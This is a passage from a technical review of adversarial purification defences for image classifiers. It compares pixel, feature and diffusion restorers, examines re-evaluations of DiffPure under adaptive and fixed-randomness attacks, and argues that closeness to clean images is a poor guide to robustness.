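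For comparison, they tested a copy of Inception v3 adversarially trained on attacks computed on several models. All figures in the table are accuracies.

| Defence | Clean | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net trained on pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
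| U-Net trained on features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net trained on logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-Net trained on labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

Accuracy on the hardest set rose from 13.8% to 69.2% when the researchers computed the loss on logits instead of pixels. The design and training images were the same, so the loss is the likely cause. The logit version also helped with categories it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on 750 categories and tested it on the other 250, accuracy at 16/255 was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a restorer.

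#### Better labels at a greater distance

The logit-trained denoiser's outputs had a greater pixel distance from the clean originals than the attacked images did. A developer choosing between the denoisers by pixel loss would therefore have rejected one of the best.

Liao and colleagues compared the perturbation each denoiser subtracted, δ̂, with the true perturbation, δ, by fitting a line δ̂ = kδ. For the pixel-trained U-Net, the slope k was below 1, so on average it removed only part of the attack. For the logit-trained version, k was above 1, so on average it subtracted more than the whole attack. The points were also widely scattered around the line, which means it changed the image considerably in other ways.

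The linear classifier shows how this can help. If k were 1.2, the restorer would cancel the attack's effect of −0.92 and then push the score a further 0.18 in the correct direction, giving 0.48, compared with 0.3 for the clean original. Adding random errors of 0.06 would reduce PSNR to 24.4 dB but barely change the score. Liao and colleagues similarly conclude that their denoiser, which they call an "anti-adversarial transformer", both removes adversarial noise and adds a favourable perturbation of its own.

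#### Which features to match

Later work suggests that the choice of layer matters. To train IMPure, their patch-rebuilding restorer, Liu and colleagues used features from VGG-19, a network separate from the classifiers they were defending. They started with the layer just before VGG-19's final probabilities and added earlier layers one at a time. The extra layers improved accuracy on clean photographs and against the one-step attack, but reduced it against three attacks designed to transfer between models. They chose the deeper layers. This fits the amplification account, since features close to the input should share some of the weaknesses of pixels.

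Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, also used a separate network, VGG-16, to train an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale, this defence reached 38.5% accuracy under a repeated-step attack, compared with 42.2% for the method of Liao and colleagues. The paper lists the same undefended accuracies for CIFAR-10 and for handwritten digits, which suggests a mistake and makes the comparison weak evidence.

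#### The attacks ignored the denoiser

All the attacks in these experiments were oblivious, so the 69.2% is not evidence that the defence resists an attacker who knows about it, and later attacks did break the defence.

Even attackers without that knowledge sometimes succeeded. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which teams submitted attacks and defences, and attackers could not inspect or query the defences. Liao's team entered four classifiers, each with its own feature-trained denoiser, and averaged their logits. The entry came first among 107 defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy against the most effective single attack was 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th on average accuracy.

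### The shape of the adversarial region

The linear classifier suggests a general picture: a perturbation changes the label if it goes far enough in a harmful direction, whatever it does in other directions. Liu and Wei turned this into a model of deep networks near a correctly classified image. They define an adversarial direction as one along which some category score changes far more than it does along a random direction. The model makes two assumptions:

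1. Adversarial directions are rare, so a random direction at right angles to one of them hardly changes the scores.
2. A straight path from the clean image along an adversarial direction crosses the classifier's decision boundary exactly once, at some distance γ within the attacker's reach.

Under these assumptions, a perturbation r at an angle θ to the adversarial direction changes the label only if

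‖r‖₂ · cos θ > γ

All perturbations of a given length form a sphere around the clean image, and those that satisfy the condition form a round cap on it, or possibly several caps if there are several adversarial directions. In the linear example, γ is 0.54 and the attack has a length of 1.66, so the cap covers every direction within 71° of the attack. Random noise of that length would almost never land in the cap, despite this wide angle, because in 3,072 dimensions almost every random direction lies within a few degrees of a right angle to the attack.

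The same geometry makes random errors unlikely to move an image out of a cap. Adding random errors of 0.06 to the attacked image would change its component along the adversarial direction by only about 0.06, but that component must fall by more than 1.1 to restore the label. The noisier restorer succeeded because it had also removed the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that restorers can also redirect a perturbation. A redirected perturbation can lose the component that changes the label while keeping its full length, and therefore its full pixel error.

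A cap can also contain perturbations that have little in common. Suppose k perturbations of length ε are at right angles to one another and equally close to the adversarial direction. Each has a component of ε/√k along that direction, so all of them can change the label if k is at most (ε/γ)². In the linear example, up to nine such perturbations can do this. A restorer that has learned to remove one harmful pattern may therefore fail to remove others.

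#### Testing the model

If the model is right, gradually turning a perturbation from a random direction towards the adversarial one should have little effect at first and then abruptly change the label. Liu and Wei tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a classifier without a restorer. For each image, they found an adversarial direction with a standard attack and drew 100 random directions. They mixed the two in proportions from α = 0 (fully random) to α = 1 (fully adversarial), keeping the ℓ2 length constant.

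The slope for each image is 1 divided by the increase in α over which accuracy across the 100 mixtures fell from 75% to 25%. The average slope was 8.9, which corresponds to about 0.11 of the way from random to adversarial. For most images, random perturbations were fairly harmless and the transition was steep. The images with much more gradual transitions tended to be ones that random perturbations alone could often push across the boundary, which conflicts with the model's first assumption.

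The result supports the model as an approximation. The same test would give a slope of about 74 in the linear example, where the attack follows the weights exactly, so the transition in the real classifier was far more gradual. Liu and Wei interpret the finite slope as a slight departure from a flat boundary.

The researchers looked for further signs of curvature in a classifier combined with a diffusion restorer, holding the restorer's random numbers fixed. Attacks computed with different random numbers did more harm than mixtures at the same angle to the most effective attack. They attribute the extra harm to attacks exploiting the curved boundary. However, unoptimised uniform noise also did more harm than the matching mixtures, so curvature may not explain the whole difference.

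### How much of an attack can safely remain

Liu and colleagues designed IMPure in the belief that a restorer needs to remove the perturbation completely. Their argument assumes that the attack's effect is linear, so a restorer that leaves one of the 16 brightness steps of the perturbation leaves a sixteenth of the effect. They did not measure this proportion in a deep network.

The proportion is correct for a linear classifier, but the conclusion does not follow. A sixteenth of the attack in the example above would lower the score by 0.058, well within the margin of 0.3. The restored image is misclassified only if the remaining effect exceeds the margin, and that depends on how far past the boundary the original attack went.

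Their own experiments are consistent with this. They used several oblivious attacks against Inception v3, on photographs the model had labelled correctly. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks search for small perturbations, little larger than misclassification requires. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps within a fixed budget, here 16/255. MDFGSM had the same budget, and its designers aimed to fool models other than the one used to compute the perturbation.

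| Restorer | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | PGD | MDFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| ComDefend, a compression network | 89.44% | 83.40% | 54.98% | 38.78% | 2.84% |
| Wavelet denoising with super-resolution | 84.84% | 78.50% | 69.72% | 42.40% | 20.44% |
| IMPure | 87.30% | 84.28% | 78.18% | 75.00% | 58.52% |

Without a restorer, all four attacks reduced accuracy almost to zero. With ComDefend, accuracy was 83.40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 2.84% under MDFGSM. Liu and colleagues explain that the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations are easier to undo because they are only just strong enough to work. They attribute the weaker results of ComDefend and the wavelet method to training on pixel loss alone. IMPure also had the advantage of training on examples of every attack in the table. The attacks also differ in the size and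 pattern of their perturbations, so the results cannot isolate the effect of pushing an image further past the decision boundary.

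## What closeness says about an attacker who knows the defence

A closeness score is an average over the attacked images that a researcher chose to restore. If those attacks were designed without considering the restorer, the score describes only how the restorer performs on those images. An adaptive attacker designs new images to defeat the restorer, and their restored versions could be much further from the clean originals than the score indicates.

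An invented restorer makes the point in its extreme form. It is a lookup table that stores every attacked image in the test set beside its clean original. It returns the original when it recognises an input, and otherwise returns the input unchanged. On the test set its MSE is zero and its feature cosine similarity is 1, yet an attacker can defeat it by changing one more pixel by one brightness step. Trained denoisers generalise far better than a table, but a low average error on one set of perturbations doesn't establish how far. A score that covered adaptive attacks would have to be a maximum over the whole budget:

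max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖R(x + δ) − x‖

If this maximum were smaller than the distance from x to the nearest misclassified image, no attack within the budget could change the label. Researchers can rarely compute this maximum for deep networks, and the scores they publish are averages.

Part of a closeness score still applies when the attacker knows the defence. The damage, R(x) − x, does not depend on the attack, so a measurement on clean images holds for any attacker. An adaptive attacker can change the other part, the surviving attack, R(x*) − R(x). A researcher could measure this part on adaptive examples, but would then already have the classifier's labels for those examples, which show directly whether the attack succeeded.

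### The feature-trained denoiser

Liao and colleagues' denoisers, trained on a classifier's features, logits or labels, kept accuracy at 73.7% or higher under oblivious attacks with a budget of 4/255. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested the code and trained model that Liao's team released, assuming an attacker who knows both the denoiser and the classifier. The denoiser is an ordinary network with no randomness, so a standard attack could treat the two as a single network. At the same budget, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. The attack also succeeded every time when the attacker chose which wrong label the classifier should give.

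Athalye and Carlini argue that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak opponent.

### How closeness can help the attacker

Strong attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. With a restorer in front of the classifier, the gradient at the input is

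∇L = J_Rᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient at the restored image, and J_R is a table of how strongly each input pixel affects each output pixel. Some restorers have no useful J_R. With JPEG's rounding, most tiny changes to the input leave the output the same and others make it jump, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence resists attacks only because its gradients are unhelpful.

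Evaluators get around the problem with the identity approximation, the most common form of BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). They run the real restorer to obtain x̂, but compute the gradient as if the restorer had returned its input unchanged. This assumes that R(x) is roughly x, which holds for JPEG over larger changes. For example, if the rounding step is 10, increasing a pattern's strength by 50 raises the rounded strength by about 50.

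A restorer with a good closeness score is likely to meet the assumption too, because

‖x̂ − x*‖₂ ≤ ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + ‖x* − x‖₂

and the budget limits the last term. Under a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 restorer whose output lies within 1 of the clean original must also stay within 2.74 of its input. Two images can be close without responding to changes in the same way, so this is a tendency and not a rule. Still, a restorer that changes little gives the attacker an easy and fairly accurate stand-in for it.

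Pixel Deflection, another defence from 2018, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then denoises the result. Athalye and Carlini used the approximation for the replacement step, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at 4/255. They could also make the classifier assign a label of their choice 97% of the time, counting an image only if it received that label in nine out of ten random restorations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* found a similar weakness in a defence that only adds random noise. On its web-shop pages, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% once the attack took the noise into account. The noise lowered accuracy on clean pages by little more than three points, as did the JPEG compression in the same test.

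### Restorers that the approximation fails to test

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how restorers respond to a clean image and finds that filters and JPEG leave it almost unchanged, while diffusion restorers alter it considerably. If an attacker computes gradients by treating a diffusion restorer as the identity, the approximate gradient points the wrong way, so the attack is weak and the defence appears strong.

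Computing better gradients requires working back through every step of the restoration, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed them through a version of the restoration with fewer steps when necessary. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by saving the intermediate images and redoing each step's calculation when they needed its gradient, so the whole calculation never had to fit in memory at once. Both teams assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

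| Restorer | Evaluation | Identity approximation | Gradients through the restorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion restorer | Lee and Kim | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, a related method with small random steps | Lee and Kim | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which predicts clean colours locally | Lee and Kim | 47.18% | 0.00% |
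| Energy-based restorer with 1,500 steps | Du and colleagues | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The approximation overstated robust accuracy by more than 30 points in every row. It is still used because it takes little compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which places a diffusion restorer in front of a fake-speech detector, uses the approximation in its adaptive test.

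#### Steering the output towards the input

GDMP allows a direct test of closeness because it can pull the picture towards the incoming image at each step, measuring the distance with either MSE or SSIM. Lee and Kim compared the MSE and SSIM versions with one that had no pull.

| Pull towards the input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, identity approximation | Robust accuracy, gradients through the restorer |
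|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| MSE | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

GDMP's pull towards the incoming image raised clean accuracy by up to six points but removed most of the protection. Tests using the identity approximation did not reveal this loss, with all three versions scoring within two points of one another. The incoming image differs from the clean original by no more than the attack budget, so a developer choosing a version by its closeness to the original might well have picked the least robust one.

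### The re-evaluations of DiffPure

Nie and colleagues' original figure of 70.64% for DiffPure already came from an attack that took the restorer into account. To save memory, they estimated the restorer's gradients with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver. When Lee and Kim changed only the gradients in their own attack, accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients through a shortened restoration. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Nie and colleagues had used, left accuracy at 63.60% even with the better gradients.

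Liu and Wei cite two later evaluations, by Xiao Li and colleagues (2025) and by Yiming Liu and colleagues (2025), and add one of their own. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Evaluation | Random numbers at the test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | New | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | New | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| Xiao Li and colleagues, 2025 | New | – | 45.83% |
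| Du and colleagues, 2026 | New | 88.8–93.3% | 41.8–45.7% |
| Liu and Wei, 2025 | Same as in the attack | 85.8% | 23.7% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Same as in the attack | 85.94% | 16.8% |

The rows cover different models and sets of images. Lee and Kim used 512 test images, and Du and colleagues used 510. With samples of that size, chance can move a result by about four points either way, so the small differences among the results from 2023 to 2026 mean little. The classifier also affects the result. Lee and Kim measured 51.13% with a larger one. *PurSAMERE* quotes 42.2% for DiffPure from the same work by Xiao Li and colleagues, and *AMRM-Pure* lists that figure with the larger classifier.

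The two fixed-randomness results come from a version of DiffPure that takes separate noising steps and has a lower clean accuracy. Liu and Wei measured 59.3% for that version with new random numbers, well above Lee and Kim's 46.84%. Fixing the randomness therefore lowered the result from 59.3% to 23.7% in Liu and Wei's experiments. Subtracting 23.7% from Lee and Kim's figure would mix this effect with other differences.

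Scoring rules can also shift a result by many points. DiffPure's reported robust accuracy under DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and retested the saved images with new random numbers, accuracy was 55.49% with one restoration per image and 61.57% with 50 combined. If an evaluator counts an attack as successful the first time any random restoration fails, some of those successes will be due to chance.

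A restorer can weaken a classifier that is already robust. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion restorer in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported, using the adjoint method, that the combination helped.

### Should the attacker know the random numbers?

An attacker who doesn't know which random numbers a restorer will draw can look for a perturbation that works on average over many draws. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. A fixed-randomness test instead gives the attacker the exact numbers. Let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the label stays correct under perturbation δ and random numbers ξ, and 0 if it does not. For the best possible attacks,

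average over ξ of [min over δ of c(δ, ξ)] ≤ min over δ of [average over ξ of c(δ, ξ)]

The left side of the formula is fixed-randomness accuracy, and the right side is accuracy when the random numbers ξ stay secret. An attacker who knows ξ can always use the perturbation that works best on average, so knowing ξ can't make the best attack weaker. Fixed-randomness accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy when ξ is secret, but only if the attack is the best possible. A weak attack can produce a measured fixed-randomness accuracy above the true value of either side.

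Suppose a restorer has ten equally likely random draws, and each is defeated by a different perturbation that fails against the other nine. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, so fixed-randomness accuracy is 0%. An attacker who must guess the draw succeeds one time in ten, so accuracy is 90%. The dispute is over whether that 90% counts as protection.

Liu and Wei regard most of such a gap as gradient masking. In their tests, perturbations computed for different random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a particular draw to 0.17. They conclude that an averaged attack is a transfer attack, computed against the average of many restorers and then used on a single one. Attacks that correlated better with the fixed-randomness perturbation did more harm, as the cap model predicts, although none of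 the attacks they tried had a correlation between 0.2 and 1. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the randomness cut accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. That test used the identity approximation, so even 29.5% may be too high.

Du and colleagues instead define the defence as the average over all its random restorations. Their main tests combined 50 restorations of each image, so the attack targeted nearly the same system that was tested. Liu and Wei's transfer objection is much weaker in that case, yet robust accuracy was still about 42%. Some of the difference from the fixed-randomness results may be real protection, but some may arise because each step of the attack averaged over only 20 draws, or because the models differed.

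Carlini and colleagues' rules also allow a defender to keep fresh random numbers secret, but a fixed-randomness test does not. *PurSAMERE* says the attacker in this test may be less practical, but presents the test as useful because it gives a reliable lower bound.

The right accuracy figure depends on how the defence is used. In the ten-draw example, an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt, but 65% of the time if they can submit the same image ten times. Fixed-randomness accuracy is the safer guide for a service that allows unlimited attempts, but it is too pessimistic if each attacker gets a single try and the random numbers are unpredictable. In both cases, DiffPure's accuracy is far below the 70.64% first reported.

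### Two claims from 2026

*PurSAMERE* avoids the dispute by fixing its random numbers, so the same input always gives the same output. It searches near the incoming image for a picture that a generative model can reconstruct well from noisy copies. The search radius is the maximum ℓ2 distance it may move the image. In the table, the oblivious attack targets the classifier alone, while the adaptive one accounts for the restorer and its random numbers.

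| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, oblivious attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

The smallest radius keeps the output closest to the input. It gives the best result against the oblivious attack and the worst against the adaptive one, so a developer who tested only oblivious attacks would rank the three settings in the reverse of their order against the adaptive attack.

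The 69.08% and the 67.9% from a longer test on 1,000 images both rely on the identity approximation alone. The paper describes its gradients as approximate and uses up to 200 attack steps to compensate, but extra steps may not help if the gradient points the wrong way. Accuracy may rise with the radius because the defence improves, or because a restorer that moves images further is less like the identity, which weakens the attack. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Given what happened to DISCO and the energy-based restorer under better gradients, the 69.08% is best treated as provisional. No outside team appears to have re-tested it.

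*AMRM-Pure* reports stronger tests. Its best version, fine-tuned with a classification loss, has a robust accuracy of 62.13% on 512 CIFAR-10 images against an attack that uses exact gradients, takes 200 steps and averages over 20 draws. The paper also reports 75.83% under AutoAttack and compares it with 63.35% for the best adversarially trained classifier in its table. But it says elsewhere that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models, so 62.13% is a fairer figure to compare with 63.35%, and it puts the restorer slightly behind the classifier.

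Even "exact gradients" may add little to a test of this restorer. Its corrections depend only on the sign of a gradient, which a tiny change in the input almost never flips, so exact differentiation treats the corrections as constants. This is equivalent to the identity approximation, unless the evaluators replaced the sign with a smoother function. The choice of hidden patches is random, but the main results include no test with fixed random numbers. As with *PurSAMERE*, no independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

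### Attacks that transfer between restorers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, tested whether a defender gains anything by keeping the choice of restorer secret. It tested eight restorers, each in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier, on 500 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the restorer under test, so it computed each attack on a substitute, a diffusion restorer with only three denoising steps, and averaged over five random draws.

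The average success rate was 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding the classifier with no restorer. Success ranged from 58.0% against a diffusion restorer called ContrastDiff to 96.2% against a noise-and-blur filter. Against DiffPure, the transferred attack succeeded on 63.6% of images, while an attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 6.0%, barely above the 4.8% that DiffPure got wrong with no attack.

Lee and Kim had seen a narrower version of this in 2023. At the shorter of the two noise settings they tried, attacking a diffusion restorer with gradients from a different sampling method was only two to three points less effective than using an attack made for the restorer itself.

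These results seem to conflict with Liu and Wei's finding that perturbations made for one set of random numbers transfer poorly to another. Averaging may explain the difference. A perturbation fitted to one draw can exploit quirks of that draw, while an averaged one has to rely on weaknesses that many draws share, and other restorers may share them too.

The attacker's complete knowledge of the shared classifier must also account for part of the success, but it can't account for all of it, because success against DiffPure was only 7.4% when the substitute was a simple averaging filter. An attacker needs a substitute about as thorough as the restorer in use, and published diffusion models are easy to obtain. The attack's success also weakens the case for switching at random between restorers, as *MagNet* does with its autoencoders, although the study included no autoencoders.

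## Correct labels from images further from the original

Diffusion restorers keep some protection even when the attacker knows their random numbers. Liu and Wei tested whether this is because the restorers bring attacked images closer to the clean originals, and found that restoration left the images several times further from the originals than the attack had.

They ran DiffPure on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, attacked with a budget of 8/255, and on the first 200 validation images of ImageNet, attacked with a budget of 4/255. DiffPure took 100 noising steps and 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and 150 of each on ImageNet. Without DiffPure, the classifiers correctly labelled 94.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.5% of the clean ImageNet images.

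### Distances before and after restoration

On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean original rose from 1.077 before restoration to 3.641 afterwards, which corresponds to a fall in PSNR from about 34.2 to 23.7 dB. The largest change to any single value grew from 0.031, the attacker's full budget, to 0.316. SSIM also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796.

The table follows the images through the process. All figures are average ℓ2 distances from the clean original.

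| Images and perturbation | Before restoration | After noising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack, 8/255 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 8/255 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 32/255 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 64/255 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise, 128/255 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, attack, 4/255 | 3.5 | 61.1 | 17.7 |

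(Liu and Wei's own table labels the 32/255 and 64/255 rows as 16/255 and 32/255, but the distances it lists fit the larger sizes.)

After restoration, images with random noise within the attacker's budget were as far from the originals as attacked images were. The final distance therefore comes mostly from the damage that restoration does to a clean image, R(x) − x, and hardly depends on the attack. Even if the whole perturbation had survived restoration, at right angles to the damage, it would account for less than 9% of the squared distance. This also makes the ImageNet distances easier to trust. Exact gradients were impractical there, so Liu and Wei used the identity approximation, but a stronger attack would probably have ended at a similar distance.

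Much of the damage comes from the noising step, which moves a CIFAR-10 image about eight times as far from the original as the attack did. The denoising steps therefore work mainly on noise that the defence itself added, and they bring the image more than halfway back. The model does remove noise from the input when there is enough of it. With input noise of 64/255, which is much larger than an adversarial perturbation, the restored image was about a third closer to the original than the noisy input was.

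Liu and Wei suggest that clean images may not lie at the peaks of the model's learned probability distribution. A model with a peak at every training image would have memorised its data and might generalise badly. If they are right, a restorer that moves images towards higher probability will also move clean images.

### The nearest sampler was the least robust

A restored image can be far from the original and still get the right label, but distance might at least rank similar restorers correctly. Liu and Wei's results provide a test, because they ran the same diffusion model with three samplers, or procedures for removing the noise. DDPM is the standard random sampler described earlier, and DDIM is deterministic. The third, reverse-only, skips the noising and feeds the incoming image directly into the denoising steps.

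| Sampler, 100 steps | ℓ2 distance from x | SSIM | Clean accuracy | Fixed-randomness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 2.810 | 0.869 | 87.5% | 10.9% |
| Reverse-only | 3.078 | 0.837 | 87.2% | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 3.641 | 0.796 | 85.5% | 23.7% |

DDIM's outputs were the closest to the originals by both PSNR and SSIM, but it had the lowest accuracy under attack, so a developer choosing by either measure would have picked the weakest of the three defences. Protection did not simply increase with distance, since DDPM moved the images furthest and came second. The samplers' order by distance did match their order by clean accuracy, although gaps of two points or less could be chance with 1,000 images. The gaps in accuracy under attack were 11 points or more, which is too large to be chance.

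The accuracy figures come from a repeated-step attack with exact gradients. Liu and Wei do not say whether they also fixed the random numbers when they measured the distances. Whether they did probably matters little, because even random noise led to the same distance for DDPM.

### Closeness in CLIP's features and between collections

Liu and Wei then asked whether a less literal measure of closeness would work better. They varied the number of steps and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between CLIP's features for each image and for its clean original, before and after restoration.

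They also computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections of images. A network turns every image into a feature vector, and the formula compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two collections of images are more similar. Because FID ignores which image came from which original, a restorer that returned the clean originals in shuffled order would have a perfect score, even though most images would get the wrong label.

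In the table, a positive CLIP figure means restoration brought the images closer to their originals, and a negative one means it moved them further away. Accuracy is again fixed-randomness accuracy.

| Steps | DDPM: CLIP distance removed | FID | Accuracy | Reverse-only: CLIP distance removed | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0285 | 0.245 | 0.1% | 0.0456 | 0.192 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.0249 | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.0359 | 0.150 | 3.5% |
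| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.154 | 8.6% | 0.0100 | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| 100 | −0.0162 | 0.140 | 23.7% | −0.0135 | 0.184 | 34.9% |
| 150 | −0.0330 | 0.139 | 35.3% | −0.0272 | 0.201 | 43.0% |

After 10 steps of DDPM, the images were closer to their originals in CLIP's features, but almost every attack still succeeded. After 150 steps, they were further away than before restoration, and accuracy was 35.3%. For each of these samplers, every increase in steps reduced CLIP closeness and raised accuracy. Greater CLIP distance is still not a reliable way to choose between restorers, because at 50 steps DDPM and reverse-only removed similar amounts of CLIP distance, but reverse-only was more than twice as accurate.

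Liu and Wei do not say which attack produced the CLIP figures, so the CLIP columns and the other columns may describe different attacked images. CLIP is also a separate model from the defended classifier, and the classifier's own features might have tracked its labels more closely.

FID tracked accuracy better for DDPM, where it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Testing only that sampler would have suggested that FID was a good guide to accuracy. For reverse-only, the lowest FID came at 20 steps, where accuracy was 3.5%, and the highest came at 150 steps, where accuracy was 43.0%. The FID figures come from repeated-step attacks. Liu and Wei had few attacked images, so they used a shorter feature vector than usual, and their values are not comparable with FID scores published elsewhere.

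*AMRM-Pure* raises a different objection, that methods which pull attacked images towards clean ones in feature space overlook how the patches within a single image relate to one another.

### Compression around the restored clean image

Liu and Wei's own explanation takes the restored clean image, R(x), as the reference point in place of x. They call R(x) the anchor point. For a perturbation η, they define the compression rate as

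C = ‖R(x + η) − R(x)‖ / ‖η‖

with the same random numbers in both restorations. At a rate of 1, the two restored images are as far apart as the inputs were. At 0, the restorer gives the same output for both. The numerator is the length of the surviving attack, and the damage does not enter the formula at all.

To estimate the rate for an image, they added random noise within the attacker's budget and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies were on average 1.004 from their centre. After restoration, that distance was 0.241 when every copy used the same random numbers and 3.282 when each copy used fresh ones. So for any one set of random numbers, the restorer moves the whole neighbourhood of the clean image far away and shrinks it.

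An attacked image can still get the correct label after this if the classifier labels R(x) correctly and the squeezed neighbourhood is too small to reach a decision boundary. Neither condition requires the restored image to be close to x. The averaging-and-brightening restorer in the earlier four-pixel example worked in the same way, cancelling the attack while moving the picture a long way in a harmless direction.

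The table lists all 15 combinations of sampler and step count that Liu and Wei tested on CIFAR-10, from weakest to strongest compression.

| Compression rate | Fixed-randomness accuracy | Sampler and steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1% | DDIM, 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1% | DDPM, 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4% | DDIM, 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6% | Reverse-only, 10 |
| 0.420 | 1.0% | DDPM, 20 |
| 0.364 | 2.2% | DDIM, 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5% | Reverse-only, 20 |
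| 0.299 | 8.6% | DDPM, 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9% | DDIM, 100 |
| 0.248 | 18.5% | Reverse-only, 50 |
| 0.241 | 15.6% | DDIM, 150 |
| 0.231 | 23.7% | DDPM, 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3% | DDPM, 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9% | Reverse-only, 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0% | Reverse-only, 150 |

Of the 105 pairs of settings, only two are in the wrong order and one is tied. The three samplers fall on a single curve, which they did not do with CLIP distance or FID.

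#### Where the curve comes from

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Liu and Wei trace its shape to the classifier. Let m be the smallest attack that changes the label of a particular image. If the restorer shrinks every perturbation by the rate C, an attack with budget ε reaches the classifier with an effective size of C · ε, so

robust accuracy ≈ the share of images with m > C · ε

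With DDPM's rate of 0.231, an attack of 8/255 acts like one of about 1.8/255, compared with 2.2/255 for DDIM and 1.6/255 for reverse-only. Even small differences in this range affect accuracy because many images have their breaking point there.

Liu and Wei found m for each image by searching over attack sizes. The values of m formed a bell curve, plus a spike at zero for the images that the classifier already got wrong. As C falls towards zero, the share of surviving labels rises along the bell curve and levels off at the clean accuracy.

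One can predict robust accuracy from the compression rate and the breaking points of the restored clean images, without attacking the restorer. Finding those breaking points requires attacking the classifier, but that takes far less compute than attacking through a diffusion model.

### Why some changes shrink and others remain

The noising step contributes little to the compression. With fixed random numbers, it adds the same noise to both images, so the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The only remaining effect is a slight shrinking of the picture, which Liu and Wei calculate cannot take the rate below about 0.90. The denoising steps must therefore produce the rest of the compression.

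They explain how with a simple model in which images follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with average μ and covariance Σ. A small step of size h towards higher probability changes an image as follows:

x → x − h · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)

Now take two images that differ by a distance a along a direction in which the data have variance σ². After the step, their difference is

(1 − h/σ²) · a

Where the variance is small, h/σ² is large and the difference shrinks quickly. Where the variance is large, the difference barely changes.

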